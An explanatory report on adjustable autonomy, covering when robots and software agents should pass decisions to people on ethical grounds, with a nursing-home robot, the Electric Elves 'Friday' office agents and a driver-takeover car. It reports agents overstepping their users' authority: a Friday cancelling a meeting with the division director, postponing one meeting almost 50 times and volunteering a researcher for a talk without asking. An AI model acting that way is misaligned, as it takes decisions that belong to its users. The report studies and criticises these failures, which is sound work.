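# Adjustable autonomy on ethical grounds: when robots should pass control to people, and when control should return

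## What it means to shift control on ethical grounds

Adjustable autonomy lets control over decisions move between a machine and a person while the machine is working. Roboticists have pursued the idea since the 1970s, mostly for robots that work in difficult places far from their operators. Control usually moves because one party would do the job better at that moment, but it can also move for an ethical reason, one that concerns values, rights or responsibility.

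De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024), in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, describe a robot that visits residents. It holds a short conversation with a resident to find out how she is, brings her pills and a glass of water, and records the visit so that a caregiver can check later whether she took the pills. It also looks in on residents with particular conditions and alerts a nurse if they need assistance. They accept that such a robot might make old people less isolated and less confused, and that it never gets angry, but it has no real compassion. They therefore want it to pass control to a person when it detects reluctant complaints, or distress that contact with robots and the absence of people may cause. Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) repeat the example in a longer research roadmap with the same main title. The robot is an illustration, and both papers list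 the automatic redistribution of control among unsolved engineering problems.

In this story, the robot found the right room, brought the right dose of pills and made its record, but it should still hand control to a caregiver.

### The vocabulary of transfer

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, define adjustable autonomy by who makes the decisions. In their definition, entities vary their own autonomy by transferring decision-making control to others, typically from a software agent to its human user. A 1999 symposium, quoted by Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, had instead defined it by level, as "dynamically adjusting the level of autonomy of an agent depending on the situation". Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible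 Robotics*, reviewed 42 papers and found six names for roughly the same thing, including variable, adaptive and sliding autonomy. Some writers use "adjustable" when a human starts the change and "adaptive" when the machine does, while others use the words interchangeably.

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that runs from full human control to full machine control. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-step scale in 1978, and the industry standard for driving automation runs from 0 to 5. Beer and colleagues base their scale for robots on who does the sensing, planning and acting in each task. At one middle step, the human and the robot both watch the surroundings, the human sets the goals and the plan, and the robot carries out the plan.

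According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, when researchers on human-robot interaction have defined autonomy precisely at all, they have mostly treated it as a single scale of human involvement. That scale works badly for ethical questions because it measures how much a person does, but not who is entitled to decide. More useful here is the distinction Bradshaw and colleagues drew in 2004, recounted by Reinmund and colleagues, between what a robot is able to do and what it is allowed to do. A transfer of control on ethical grounds can change what the robot is allowed to do without changing its abilities.

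In this report, the robot gives control to a person in a handover and takes control from a person in a takeover. A handback returns control to whoever held it before the last transfer. Writers on road vehicles sometimes use "takeover" to mean that the driver takes control from the car, and *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots* (2023) follows that usage. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle...*, instead describes the machine as taking over.

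Who may start a transfer is a separate matter from who receives control. Reinmund and colleagues sort systems by the starter:

- **Human initiative.** Only the operator, the person who supervises the robot, can change its autonomy. The robot may ask. Bush and colleagues built one that requested a switch when it predicted that it might fail, and the operator could refuse.
- **System initiative.** Software makes the change by itself.
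- **Mixed initiative.** Either side may start a transfer. Chiou and colleagues found that this improved performance and eased the operator's workload in simulated navigation, compared with human initiative alone.

Most of these experiments involve one human, who can both start a transfer and receive control. The nursing home has at least two, the resident and the caregiver. The robot may start the transfer, or the resident may start it by asking for a nurse, and in both cases the caregiver receives control. The resident may never control the robot, although the transfer is for her sake.

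### Four ordinary reasons, and how an ethical one differs

Performance is the most common reason to shift control. Doroodgar and colleagues, whose work on search-and-rescue robots is in the Reinmund review, wrote a learning algorithm that gives each task to the operator or the robot, whichever it predicts will be more efficient. A nursing-home robot that delivers pills would seldom call a caregiver under this rule, because waiting for her takes time and doesn't improve the delivery. Handing over control on ethical grounds makes the task less efficient without any gain that the algorithm measures.

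Control may also shift because a user doesn't trust the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues present adjustable autonomy partly as a way to deal with users who have no confidence in a system, and Falcone and Castelfranchi mention keeping the client's trust as a reason for control to pass back and forth. For example, an operator who doubts the robot's steering takes the joystick. But a care-home resident might trust her robot completely and ask for nobody else. Some critics hold that social robots offer such residents illusory relationships that may manipulate them emotionally. If the critics are right, a caregiver should visit this resident in particular, and control would shift out of concern for her even though she trusts the robot.

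Liability is another reason to pass control to a person. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) describe an "accountability gap", in which existing law and morality do not settle who is accountable for what an autonomous system does. Passing control to a named person fills the gap, at least on paper. The nursing-home robot's record has a similar effect, because a caregiver can use it to check whether the resident took her medicine, so somebody can be held accountable for a missed dose. But if the resident does not want the pills, the record makes the caregiver accountable only afterwards and leaves the robot to deal with the refusal. An ethical handover would involve the caregiver while there is still a decision to make. Methnani and colleagues make a related point about meaningful human control when they insist that a person who is present but lacks the information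 or the means to influence a machine does not control it.

The last ordinary reason to shift control is the machine's own limits. Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues (2024), in the editorial *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming*, describe a robot by Conlon and colleagues that checks during a mission how well its model of the world fits reality. When the check detects a poor fit, the robot works out how confident it is of reaching its goals and reports this to the operator, who can then choose a suitable level of autonomy. Improving the robot's model reduces how often it needs to call the operator.

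An ethical reason for shifting control can remain after every such improvement. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistive robot named ALMI, whose designers write its obligations as SLEEC rules. These rules state what a robot must do in a given condition for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural reasons. One rule lets ALMI make an emergency call after the user has fallen only if the user assents. The robot is able to place the call, but the user decides whether strangers come to the house, and a flawless fall detector would not change that. The paper points out that the rule does not cover an unresponsive user, who cannot assent. Whoever gives a decision to the user also has to settle what happens when the user cannot make it.

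This suggests testing whether control would still have to move if the robot did the task perfectly. It would for the emergency call to a conscious user, but the nursing-home case is less clear. The handover there could be read as a result of the robot's limits, since the robot lacks compassion and a more capable one might supply it. Autili and colleagues partly invite this reading, because they also suggest that robots could display empathetic behaviour to win trust. The case for the caregiver then has to rest on the claim that the resident is owed real compassion rather than a display of it.

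Some evidence suggests that people care about this difference. A literature study by Alfieri and colleagues, cited in the roadmap, found that people generally view machines negatively when they replace humans and favourably when they enhance them. The roadmap's example of negatively viewed replacement is care robots taking over from human caregivers. These attitudes don't prove that anyone is owed a human caregiver, but they count against treating the handover as a stopgap until robots improve.

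### When the robot would take control

So far control has passed from the robot to a person. When the robot takes control instead, the opposite worry arises, that it will override somebody who was entitled to choose. Falcone and Castelfranchi analysed this problem for software agents in 1999 by ranking how far a helper departs from what its client delegated. The pill round can illustrate their ranks, though they did not use it.

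| Kind of help | What the helper does | On the pill round |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Adopts exactly what the client delegated | Brings the pills at eight, as asked |
| Overhelp | Does more, without changing the client's plan | Brings the pills and a snack to take with them |
| Critical help | Reaches the result by a changed plan | Brings the pills at nine because the resident is asleep |
| Critical overhelp | Does more and changes the plan | Comes at nine and brings the snack |
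| Hyper-critical help | Serves interests the client had not considered, and drops the task | Leaves out the pills because it judges that she needs rest more |

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting clashes "collaborative conflicts" because they arise from the helper's attempts to help better. They also see a trade-off, since a more intelligent and autonomous agent obeys less quickly and is more likely to deliver something the client did not expect. Even a helper that, like theirs, has no goals of its own and judges the client's interests correctly may have no right to act on them against the client's wishes.

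A robot can take partial control. *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots* discusses powered prostheses and joystick-controlled arms in situations where the user has no time to react. The device could require a stronger signal from the user before it moves towards an obstacle. Risky movements would then take more effort than safe ones, but the user could still make them. The paper also recommends keeping full control readily accessible to a user who wishes to take it. This is a modest answer to the problem of overriding people, and it works only where resistance in the controls is enough to prevent the harm.

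### Hard and soft ethics

Shifting control on ethical grounds requires specifying which ethics applies. Engineers in this field borrow a distinction between hard and soft ethics from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), he describes hard ethics as the moral reasoning about rights, duties and values that goes into making new law or challenging existing law. His examples include the dismantling of apartheid and Iceland's requirement that employers prove they pay men and women equally. Soft ethics covers the same moral ground but concerns what one ought to do beyond complying with existing regulation, without trying to change or evade it. He pictures the space for soft ethics as a trapezoid with feasibility as its base, legal compliance and human rights as its two sides, and an open top. He therefore argues that soft ethics is appropriate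 only where the law is already morally sound.

In the engineers' simpler version, De Sanctis and colleagues use "hard ethics" for the rules laid down in legislation, which they take to be collectively accepted values, and "soft ethics" for personal preferences. In the nursing-home example, data protection law limits what the robot may do with any resident's health data, but it may well leave open whether a robot or a nurse asks a resident about her pain at night. One resident finds it humiliating to discuss this with a machine and her neighbour finds it humiliating to discuss it with a person, so the robot has to observe the same hard ethics with both women but a different soft ethics with each.

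Floridi uses "hard ethics" to mean the reasoning that shapes the law, but the engineers use it to mean the content of the law. His "soft ethics" is for companies and governments, which have to work out what is right when the law is silent, while the engineers use the term for each user's preferences. This makes the engineering tractable, because a machine can store a preference and compare it with a planned action. It also lowers the standard, because Floridi's soft ethics concerns what one ought to do, which a person can be wrong about, whereas a preference only has to be held by someone. When the robot hands over control because of a resident's soft ethics in the engineers' sense, it respects her choice without assessing whether that choice was good.

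Deciding who should be in control may require only respect for people's preferences. *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots* cites studies of powered wheelchairs and robotic arms in which users varied widely in how much autonomy they wanted the device to have. No single setting would suit them all. This is part of the motive for HALO, an Italian project by the team that wrote the roadmap, on shifting autonomy from systems to people for ethical reasons.

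### How much of the research uses ethical criteria

Judging from the two main reviews, very little research on adjustable autonomy considers ethical grounds for shifting control. Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019), in *Adjustable autonomy*, surveyed 171 papers and examined 78 of them in detail. Reinmund and colleagues list the six design requirements that came out of this work. The requirements cover how to define autonomy, how to measure it, which modes to offer, which agent controls the changes, how humans and agents interact, and how to evaluate the adjustments, but not whose values should count.

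Reinmund and colleagues considered the question of responsibility in the 42 papers they reviewed, which date from 2010 to 2021. Search and rescue was the most common application, with 13 papers, followed by military use, with nine. They conclude that the values behind the research are "predominantly performance-based". Experimenters measured errors, completion times and collisions, and asked participants how hard the work had felt. They studied only the role of the operator, not that of a passenger, bystander or patient. The operators were students from the researchers' own universities in 11 of the 28 experiments, and members of the research team in several more.

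People's preferences played a minor role in the reviewed studies. Five studies measured acceptance by recording which control mode participants liked better. In one survey, older adults reported how they would respond if a social robot changed its autonomy, either by itself or at their request. This is the closest the sample comes to consulting a nursing-home resident. Two papers reserved certain "sensitive" tasks for human control, though the review does not say whether "sensitive" meant morally delicate or easy to get wrong. Small and colleagues came closest to using an ethical criterion. They assigned a level of autonomy to each segment of a task before the robot started, partly so that designers could state where automation would operate and keep it within legal and ethical limits.

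The search method partly explains why ethics appears so rarely in the review. Reinmund and colleagues looked for papers that used an established name for adjustable autonomy and described an implementation, and they favoured prominent venues and well-cited work. A philosopher's paper on when a robot should defer would not have qualified. The review does show that, up to 2021, the engineers who build these systems had hardly treated ethics as a reason to switch control.

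More recent work goes slightly further. The 2024 editorial by Theodorou and colleagues introduces four papers, all on task allocation or on how users perceive robots and adjust the robots' autonomy. One of them, by Verhagen and colleagues, proposes a way to test whether such allocation gives people meaningful control, using firefighters as an example. Explicit ethical rules have come from a related line of research. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies where an assistive robot's abilities and surroundings put ethical principles at risk, and from this derives nine SLEEC rules that constrain the robot's behaviour. It leaves the user's severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission logic, whereas the ALMI robot's designers included the call after a fall in their SLEEC rules. Engineers who use the same kind of rule evidently do not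 yet agree on which parts of a robot's job are ethical.

### Four questions for any such system

A system that shifts control on ethical grounds must determine what triggers the transfer, whose values count, whether whoever receives control is able to act, and how control returns.

Reinmund and colleagues found that the task, the operator, the robot or its environment can trigger a transfer of control. A resident's distress doesn't fit neatly into these categories, since she is not the operator and it seems odd to count her as part of the environment. Distress is also hard to detect. Software can infer emotions from a face or a voice, but De Sanctis and colleagues warn that this is risky, and they note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that listens for distress also picks up everything else in the room, so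 a trigger meant to protect dignity may reduce privacy. Designers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance when control will transfer, but they will then miss situations they did not foresee.

An old woman's relatives, friends, care workers and physicians may want different things from her care robot, which raises the question of whose values count. Autili and colleagues also see a conflict between individual preferences and collective needs. A resident who wants a person at every visit is asking for a nurse whom other residents on the corridor also need.

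Even when a robot hands over control for ethical reasons, it needs a person who is available, aware of the situation and willing to take charge. Research on self-driving cars shows that people's attention declines when they have had nothing to do for a long time. Endsley, a specialist in human factors, notes that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they must step in. A caregiver may also be busy in another room. Scerri and colleagues criticise designs that make a single, rigid transfer of control, because a person who does not respond can hold up everyone else who depends on the decision.

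Reinmund and colleagues classify systems by who starts a change, what changes, when the decision to change is made and why. They treat the return of control as just another change. This is reasonable when control shifts because of performance, since it can go back as soon as the other party would do better. The nursing-home example stops at the handover. If contact with the robot caused the resident's distress, the distress may come back if the robot resumes its round as soon as the caregiver leaves. Somebody also has to decide whether the robot should come in at all the next morning.

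## Electric Elves: deciding when an agent should pass a decision to a person

A machine that hands a decision to a person may not get an answer, and other people may be waiting for one. Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, was an early attempt to calculate what the machine should do in the meantime. From June to December 2000, a research group there used software agents to handle part of its office routine. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of about 15 agents, nine of which each represented one person.

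The designers called these personal agents Fridays, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday tracked its user through her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and GPS outside it. If she seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, the Friday could postpone the meeting, announce that she would not attend, or ask her what to do. It also ordered her lunch and bid on her behalf in the auctions that decided who would present at the weekly research meeting.

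Little of this was ethically important, and Scerri and colleagues wanted good decisions with few drawbacks for the team. But they worked out precisely the drawbacks of leaving a decision with a person, and these also apply when a robot does so for an ethical reason.

### Why a single transfer failed

Friday seldom had certain information about where its user was or what she intended. It could ask her, but constant questions would have defeated the purpose of having an agent. Earlier researchers had proposed several rules for when an agent should hand over a decision. Horvitz and colleagues had the agent do so when the expected benefit exceeded that of acting alone. Gunderson and Martin used the agent's uncertainty as the trigger, and Dorais and colleagues used the harm that a mistake could do. These rules were mostly for one agent with one user, who would answer promptly.

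Scerri and colleagues first had each Friday learn when to ask its user. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked its user which action she preferred and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program used her answers to build two decision trees (branching sets of rules), one to choose the action and one to choose who should decide.

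The system broke down when users did not reply. Friday waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat waiting in the meeting room. The designers therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock it produced some dramatic failures. One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because the learning program had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly applying a learned rule that ignored the other participants. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

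Waiting indefinitely and acting after five minutes are both fixed plans. Friday followed them whether the user was at her desk or out of the building, and whether a mistake would annoy one colleague or the head of the division. A plan that depended on these circumstances would have prevented the cancellations and the 50 delays.

The presentation is a harder case. The designers also attributed it to overgeneralisation, which treats the problem as only a wrong guess about Tambe's willingness. If Friday had guessed right, Tambe would have been content, but he still would not have volunteered, because nobody had asked him. The group could have used its ordinary authority to assign him the slot, but accurately predicting that he would consent is not the same as assigning him the slot or getting his consent. Of the four failures, this is the only one that would still be objectionable if the agent's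 judgement had been perfect.

### The problem in formal terms

Scerri and colleagues then defined the problem from scratch. Each instance has six elements, written ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | When a user may be late for a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent | Friday |
| α | The joint activity of the team | The meeting |
| ρ | The agent's role in that activity | Making sure that its user arrives at the scheduled time |
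| ≍ | Coordination constraints between the roles | Everyone arrives at the same time |
| d | The decision | Whether the user will attend at that time |
| E | Those who could make the decision | The user and Friday |

The agent can transfer the decision to anyone in E, including itself, any number of times. A person who receives the decision may answer badly, late or not at all. She may not know that she has control, for example if the question is in an email that she hasn't opened. The agent can also change the coordination constraints. In the meeting case this usually means postponing the meeting, which inconveniences the other participants but gives the user longer to reply.

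A transfer-of-control strategy is a conditional sequence of these two kinds of action. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision. In the paper's notation, H gives the decision to the human, A has the agent make it, and D changes the constraints. The rule behind the failures was H(5)A, in which the agent asks, waits five minutes, then decides alone. A more flexible strategy is HDA, in which the agent asks, buys time, then decides alone.

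In both strategies, the agent takes the decision back if the user doesn't respond, whether she declined to decide or never saw the question. That may be acceptable for a meeting time, but it would be a poor way to handle a decision that belongs to her.

### What a strategy is worth

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, meaning its average value over everything that might happen. In slightly simplified notation, the general formula is

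EU = ∫ p(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt, taken over all times t from 0 onwards.

Here p(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control at that time, and W(t) is what it costs the team to have waited until then. Quality covers both the chance of a mistake and how much the mistake would cost. For the strategy of asking, waiting until time T and then deciding alone, the formula becomes

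EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [h(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [a(T) − W(T)],

where h and a are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and S(T) is the probability that she has not replied by T. Buying time at a moment Δ costs a fixed amount c and sets the clock back by v minutes. If the decision then comes at time t, the team's total cost is W(Δ) + W(t − v) − W(Δ − v) + c.

In an example with invented numbers, Friday's decision is worth 6 and the user's is worth 10. Her reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so until she replies, her chance of replying in the next minute is the same however long Friday has waited. Waiting t minutes lowers the value to the team by 0.05t², which is 0.8 for 4 minutes and 20 for 20 minutes.

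If Friday decides alone at once, the result is 6. If it asks and waits indefinitely, the user's decision is worth 10, but waiting subtracts 10 on average, which leaves 0. (A wait of exactly 10 minutes would subtract only 5, but occasional very long waits double the average loss.) Asking and waiting for at most 4 minutes is better than either, with a result of 6.70. The user has a 33 per cent chance of replying in time, so the decision is worth 7.32 on average, and waiting subtracts 0.62.

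Four minutes is the best limit here. Each further minute of waiting adds roughly a one in ten chance of getting the user's decision, which is better by 4 points, so it is worth about 0.4 points. The points lost per further minute rise steadily and exceed 0.4 after the fourth.

### When the agent may not decide

If the user has the right to make the decision, Friday may not make it for her, however late she replies. Friday can then only ask and wait, and the result falls from 6.70 to 0, a drop larger than the original value of Friday's own decision.

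The result changes a great deal if Friday can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, at a penalty of 1, and nobody starts waiting until the new starting time. Friday asks the user and postpones the meeting immediately. The user then has a 78 per cent chance of replying before the new starting time. If she does not, Friday is in the same position as before and may be able to postpone again.

| Postponements available | Result if Friday may decide in the end | Result if only the user may decide | Approximate cost of the ban |
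|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.70 | 0 | 6.7 |
| One | 8.26 | 6.77 | 1.5 |
| Two | 8.61 | 8.28 | 0.3 |
| Three | 8.69 | 8.62 | 0.1 |

With three postponements, the ban does almost no harm, because the user will nearly always have replied by then. So a designer who wants to leave a decision with a person can make that much more practical by finding something harmless for the machine to do while it waits.

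Each postponement uses up other people's time, so it isn't harmless. The Friday that made almost 50 postponements failed to take this into account. In the deployed system, the designers gave each further delay of the same meeting a larger penalty than the one before, and made the penalty for the fourth infinite. Postponing is also a decision. If a Friday lets its user decide whether to attend, but moves the meeting three times while waiting for her answer, it has still made decisions that affect everyone else.

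Leaving the decision with the user looks much worse in the project's own figures than in the illustration. For a small meeting with the user in her office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked and then decided, and −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, indefinite waiting came to about −2 × 10¹⁷. They concluded that Friday should never wait indefinitely, which is what a ban on deciding for the user would require it to do. But the huge losses come from their assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Real colleagues would start without her or go back to their desks. Anyone who uses such a model to argue that respecting a person's right to decide does too much harm should first check how the penalty for taking up other people's time was set.

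### Choosing among strategies

Scerri and colleagues use three lemmas to show that no strategy is best in every situation. The first is that the agent should eventually take the decision back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. It should therefore never take the decision back if waiting costs do not accelerate and the user remains equally likely to reply. The second is that buying time is worthwhile when it reduces waiting costs by more than its own cost. In the case they plot, this happens mainly when the user's chance of replying is neither very low nor very high, since an unreachable user will not use the extra time and a prompt one does not need it. The third is that for any number of delays, there is some situation in which exactly that number is best.

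Friday therefore used a Markov decision process to choose a strategy that suited the situation. Such a process describes a problem mathematically as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A standard procedure called value iteration then computes a policy, which gives the best action for every state.

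For Friday, a state records who has control, whether that person has replied, the time, where the user is, and when the team expects to meet. Friday can transfer control, change the meeting or wait. Waiting, postponing the meeting and contacting the user all reduce the reward, and a phone message reduces it more than a dialog box on her screen. The reward rises if the meeting takes place, and further if she attends. A single meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because the designers divided time finely.

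In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday asks the user what to do if she has not arrived five minutes before the meeting. If she still isn't there when the meeting should start, Friday waits. Five minutes later it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority. Friday chooses these actions by weighing how likely each possible outcome is and how bad it would be, not by following a sequence written in advance, so it would do something else if the user moved to another building.

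The process also assumes that a user who replies is right. This is close to true by definition when she reports whether she is willing to present, but it is a convenient simplification when she estimates her arrival time, since people misjudge how long they will take.

### What the tests showed

Over seven months the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. The group also chose its presenters by auction. The software settled five of the seven auctions, and a person settled the other two in exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Scerri and colleagues report that the four dramatic failures never recurred after they introduced the Markov decision process, and that the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early.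 These results are good evidence that the new method worked better than the old one, but weaker evidence of how outsiders would have responded to the system, because the users belonged to the group that built it.

The utility figures do not capture some effects on the users. Users felt they had less privacy because their locations were shown on a web page. Some began to arrive a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late and moved the meeting. These users were adapting to the authority of agents that were meant to serve them. A later retrospective, *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), lists privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons, although the team had originally set out to study coordination among software agents. The AI Incident Database now lists the project under the title "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social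 Norms".

To test whether strategies were needed beyond one office, Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible deciders. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, the agent usually did best to give the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When waiting was very harmful, it gave that member a brief chance to decide and then decided itself. Elaborate strategies were useful when the harm from waiting was between these extremes. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) later applied such strategies to many drones and a few people.

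Another set of experiments varied one penalty at a time and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask the user. As the penalty for changing the team's arrangements increased, the number of these states rose and then fell. When the penalty is very small, Friday can postpone the meeting without asking, because a mistake does little damage. When it is very large, Friday can confidently rule out postponing, and it more often tells the team that the user isn't coming. Only in the middle range is the right choice uncertain enough to justify asking her. Increasing the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting produced a similar curve for a different reason. When that penalty was very large, Friday acted without asking, even though its decisions were poor, because the user might reply too slowly.

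This policy is a sensible way to save effort, but it would be a strange way to treat someone who was entitled to be asked. Friday would ask her about moderately important decisions but not the most important ones, where it either had high confidence in its decision or had little time.

### Users' constraints

Once the system was running, users wanted to make sure that certain decisions came to them. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe this as a demand for safety guarantees that may go beyond the policy the agent calculates to be best. They let users set four kinds of constraint: forbidding a state, forbidding an action in a state, requiring a state, or requiring an action.

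Some users forbade their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime. Others reserved the decision for themselves in certain states by forbidding every action except asking. A user might do this for times when she is in her office as a meeting is due to start, because she knows she will always answer then. The policy must give a forbidden action a probability of zero and a required action a probability of one. If every action in some state is forbidden, the agent must avoid that state and any earlier action that might lead to it.

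The planning procedure ranks policies first by whether they might break a prohibition, then by how many requirements they fulfil, and only then by expected utility. Scerri and colleagues prove that it finds a policy with no risk of breaking a prohibition whenever one exists, even if another policy has higher expected utility. They also combined ten constraints from all the users and applied them to a process with 2,760 states. The constraints ruled out 1,180 states and cut planning time by 28 per cent. No single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, so the utility calculation still determined most of the agent's behaviour.

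The paper presents constraints mainly as a way for users to pass on information. A user knows how good her decisions are and how quickly she replies, but she can't express this as probabilities and rewards, so she states a rule instead. On this view, constraints make up for a poor model and would be unnecessary with a perfect one. A user might also enter the same rule because she thinks the decision is hers to make. The software would apply the rule in both cases, but only the second reason would justify keeping it after the model improved.

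### Can a moral reason have a price?

The alternative to a constraint is to add a penalty for the wrong done to the user. In the illustration, suppose Friday incurs a moral penalty of m whenever it makes a decision that belongs to her. It then does best to stop waiting after 4 + m minutes. With a penalty of 10, Friday waits up to 14 minutes instead of 4, and the chance that it makes the decision itself falls from 67 to 25 per cent.

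The penalty therefore gives the user some protection, but it doesn't reserve the decision for her. However large m is, Friday will eventually decide if she stays silent, because the loss from waiting grows faster and faster. The protection also weakens as more colleagues attend the meeting, because waiting then causes a greater total loss. If a larger meeting doubles that loss, Friday stops waiting after 7 minutes and decides in half of all cases.

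A finite penalty can sometimes work as well as a ban. If the harm from waiting grew by a steady 1 per minute instead of accelerating, any penalty above 6 would make Friday wait indefinitely, as the first lemma implies. But the designer would have to know in advance how fast the harm grows to set the penalty high enough, and would be relying on that growth never to accelerate.

An infinite penalty, which the designers used to rule out a fourth delay, resembles a ban but causes problems when every available action carries some risk of a breach. Every action then has an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The constraint procedure handles this case better because it can still rank such policies by requirements and utility. However, it records only whether a policy might break a prohibition, not how likely that is. It therefore puts a policy with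 a tiny risk of a breach in the same class as one that is certain to commit it, and the agent would choose the certain breach if it had the higher utility. The software can at least detect the conflict and notify the user.

The argument for penalizing an action instead of banning it is strongest where a ban would have terrible results. For example, a care robot that may call for help only if the user assents could not call if she were unconscious. If the designer had instead set a penalty for calling without her assent, the robot would eventually call. But the penalty gives the right answer for the wrong reason, since the same robot might also call against the wishes of a conscious woman if it rated her fall as serious enough. The call is justified because an unconscious person cannot exercise her right to decide, and an exception to the rule captures this better than a penalty does. Designers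 of care robots now write such exceptions into SLEEC rules.

Some moral reasons come in degrees. The worse a nursing-home resident's distress gets, the more reason the robot has to call a caregiver, and it has to weigh that distress against the needs of the resident next door, so it makes sense to treat distress as a cost. An entitlement to decide is different because it is supposed to hold even when someone else could get a better result. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) took from Asimov the idea that an agent should put protecting people from harm above obeying their orders, and asked how it should resolve conflicts between its goals and the need to avoid harm. A strict ranking can be too rigid for harms, which vary in size, but it seems about right for decisions that belong to someone, provided that the designer has thought about when the entitlement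 lapses. Costs can then govern whatever the entitlement leaves open, such as how to reach the person who should decide and how long to postpone a meeting.

### The same rules for present-day agents

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of agents based on large language models should return to this work. Their survey of research on how people and software agents work together, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, gives the hypothetical example of a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. It may be acceptable for the assistant to reschedule a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. Tambe's Friday cancelled such a meeting in 2000. The new assistant can read and write fluently, but its user will usually have told it much more about the result she wants than about which decisions she wants to make herself.

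Mirsky and colleagues propose that transfer-of-control rules govern when such an agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorisation or returns control. The calculation would need more inputs than Friday's, because a software tool may have unexpected effects, some actions cannot be undone, and an action may already be under way by the time the user answers. The survey also warns against asking for approval too often, since repeated requests burden users. Passing a decision to a person also achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it, so the agent would have to estimate both whether she will reply and whether she can judge the matter.

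In the survey, constraints are limits on an agent's resources, tools and range of tasks, which users could set without specifying every action. Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent can model how its behaviour will affect what people delegate to it later. They insist that an agent gaining more autonomy in this way must still respect the limits a user has chosen. They therefore favour constraints, at least for decisions that users have expressly reserved.

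The survey proposes a direction for research but reports no trial of it. It acknowledges that guarantees proved for a particular model may fail when an agent misinterprets language or lacks relevant information. The proof about Friday's constraints holds for states that the designers had listed. Software can check whether a meeting has been moved to noon, but it can't check in the same way whether something is important to its user. An assistant that misjudges importance can break a rule against cancelling anything important, even if its planning procedure works perfectly.

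## A car that takes control from its driver and returns it

A car about to hit the vehicle in front cannot delay its decision, as Friday, the office agent, often could by postponing a meeting. The person the car might ask is also already holding the wheel. In January 2019, Narayanan, a computer scientist in Auckland, proposed that such a car could work out for itself when taking control is morally justified and when to give control back. He tested the idea only in simulation.

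When Narayanan wrote, four people had died in crashes involving partly automated cars. He thought better sensors would not be enough, because a car also needs some sense that killing people is wrong. He rejected a built-in command never to cause harm, since it gives the car no guidance when every option harms someone. He preferred to give the car a few principles so modest that nobody would object to them and have it derive detailed rules from them.

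### Two principles and two scales

In his main example, a person is driving along a multi-lane highway while sensors track the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's position in its lane and its speed. Two principles govern the takeover:

- If taking control is right and also good, the car should take control.
- If taking control is wrong and also bad, the car should leave control with the driver.

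The scale from "right" to "wrong" concerns the duty to act in the situation that the sensors detect. Narayanan calls it deontological, meaning based on duties. The scale from "good" to "bad" concerns how taking control affects the driver's autonomy, and he calls it consequentialist, meaning based on results. He calls the combination virtue ethics, on the grounds that a good controller considers both.

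Neither principle covers a takeover that is right but bad. A collision may be likely enough to create a duty to act, while the driver has seen the danger and has her own plan for avoiding it. Preventing harm then conflicts with respecting the driver, and a car would most need a principle for this case.

### Fuzzy logic

Narayanan uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to place a situation on the two scales. *Foundations of Fuzzy Logic*, a guide from MathWorks, whose software he used, illustrates the idea with tallness. A strict cutoff at six feet could classify one person as tall and another of almost the same height as not tall. A fuzzy definition instead gives each person a degree of tallness between 0 and 1, such as 0.95 or 0.3. The curve that converts height into this degree is called a membership function.

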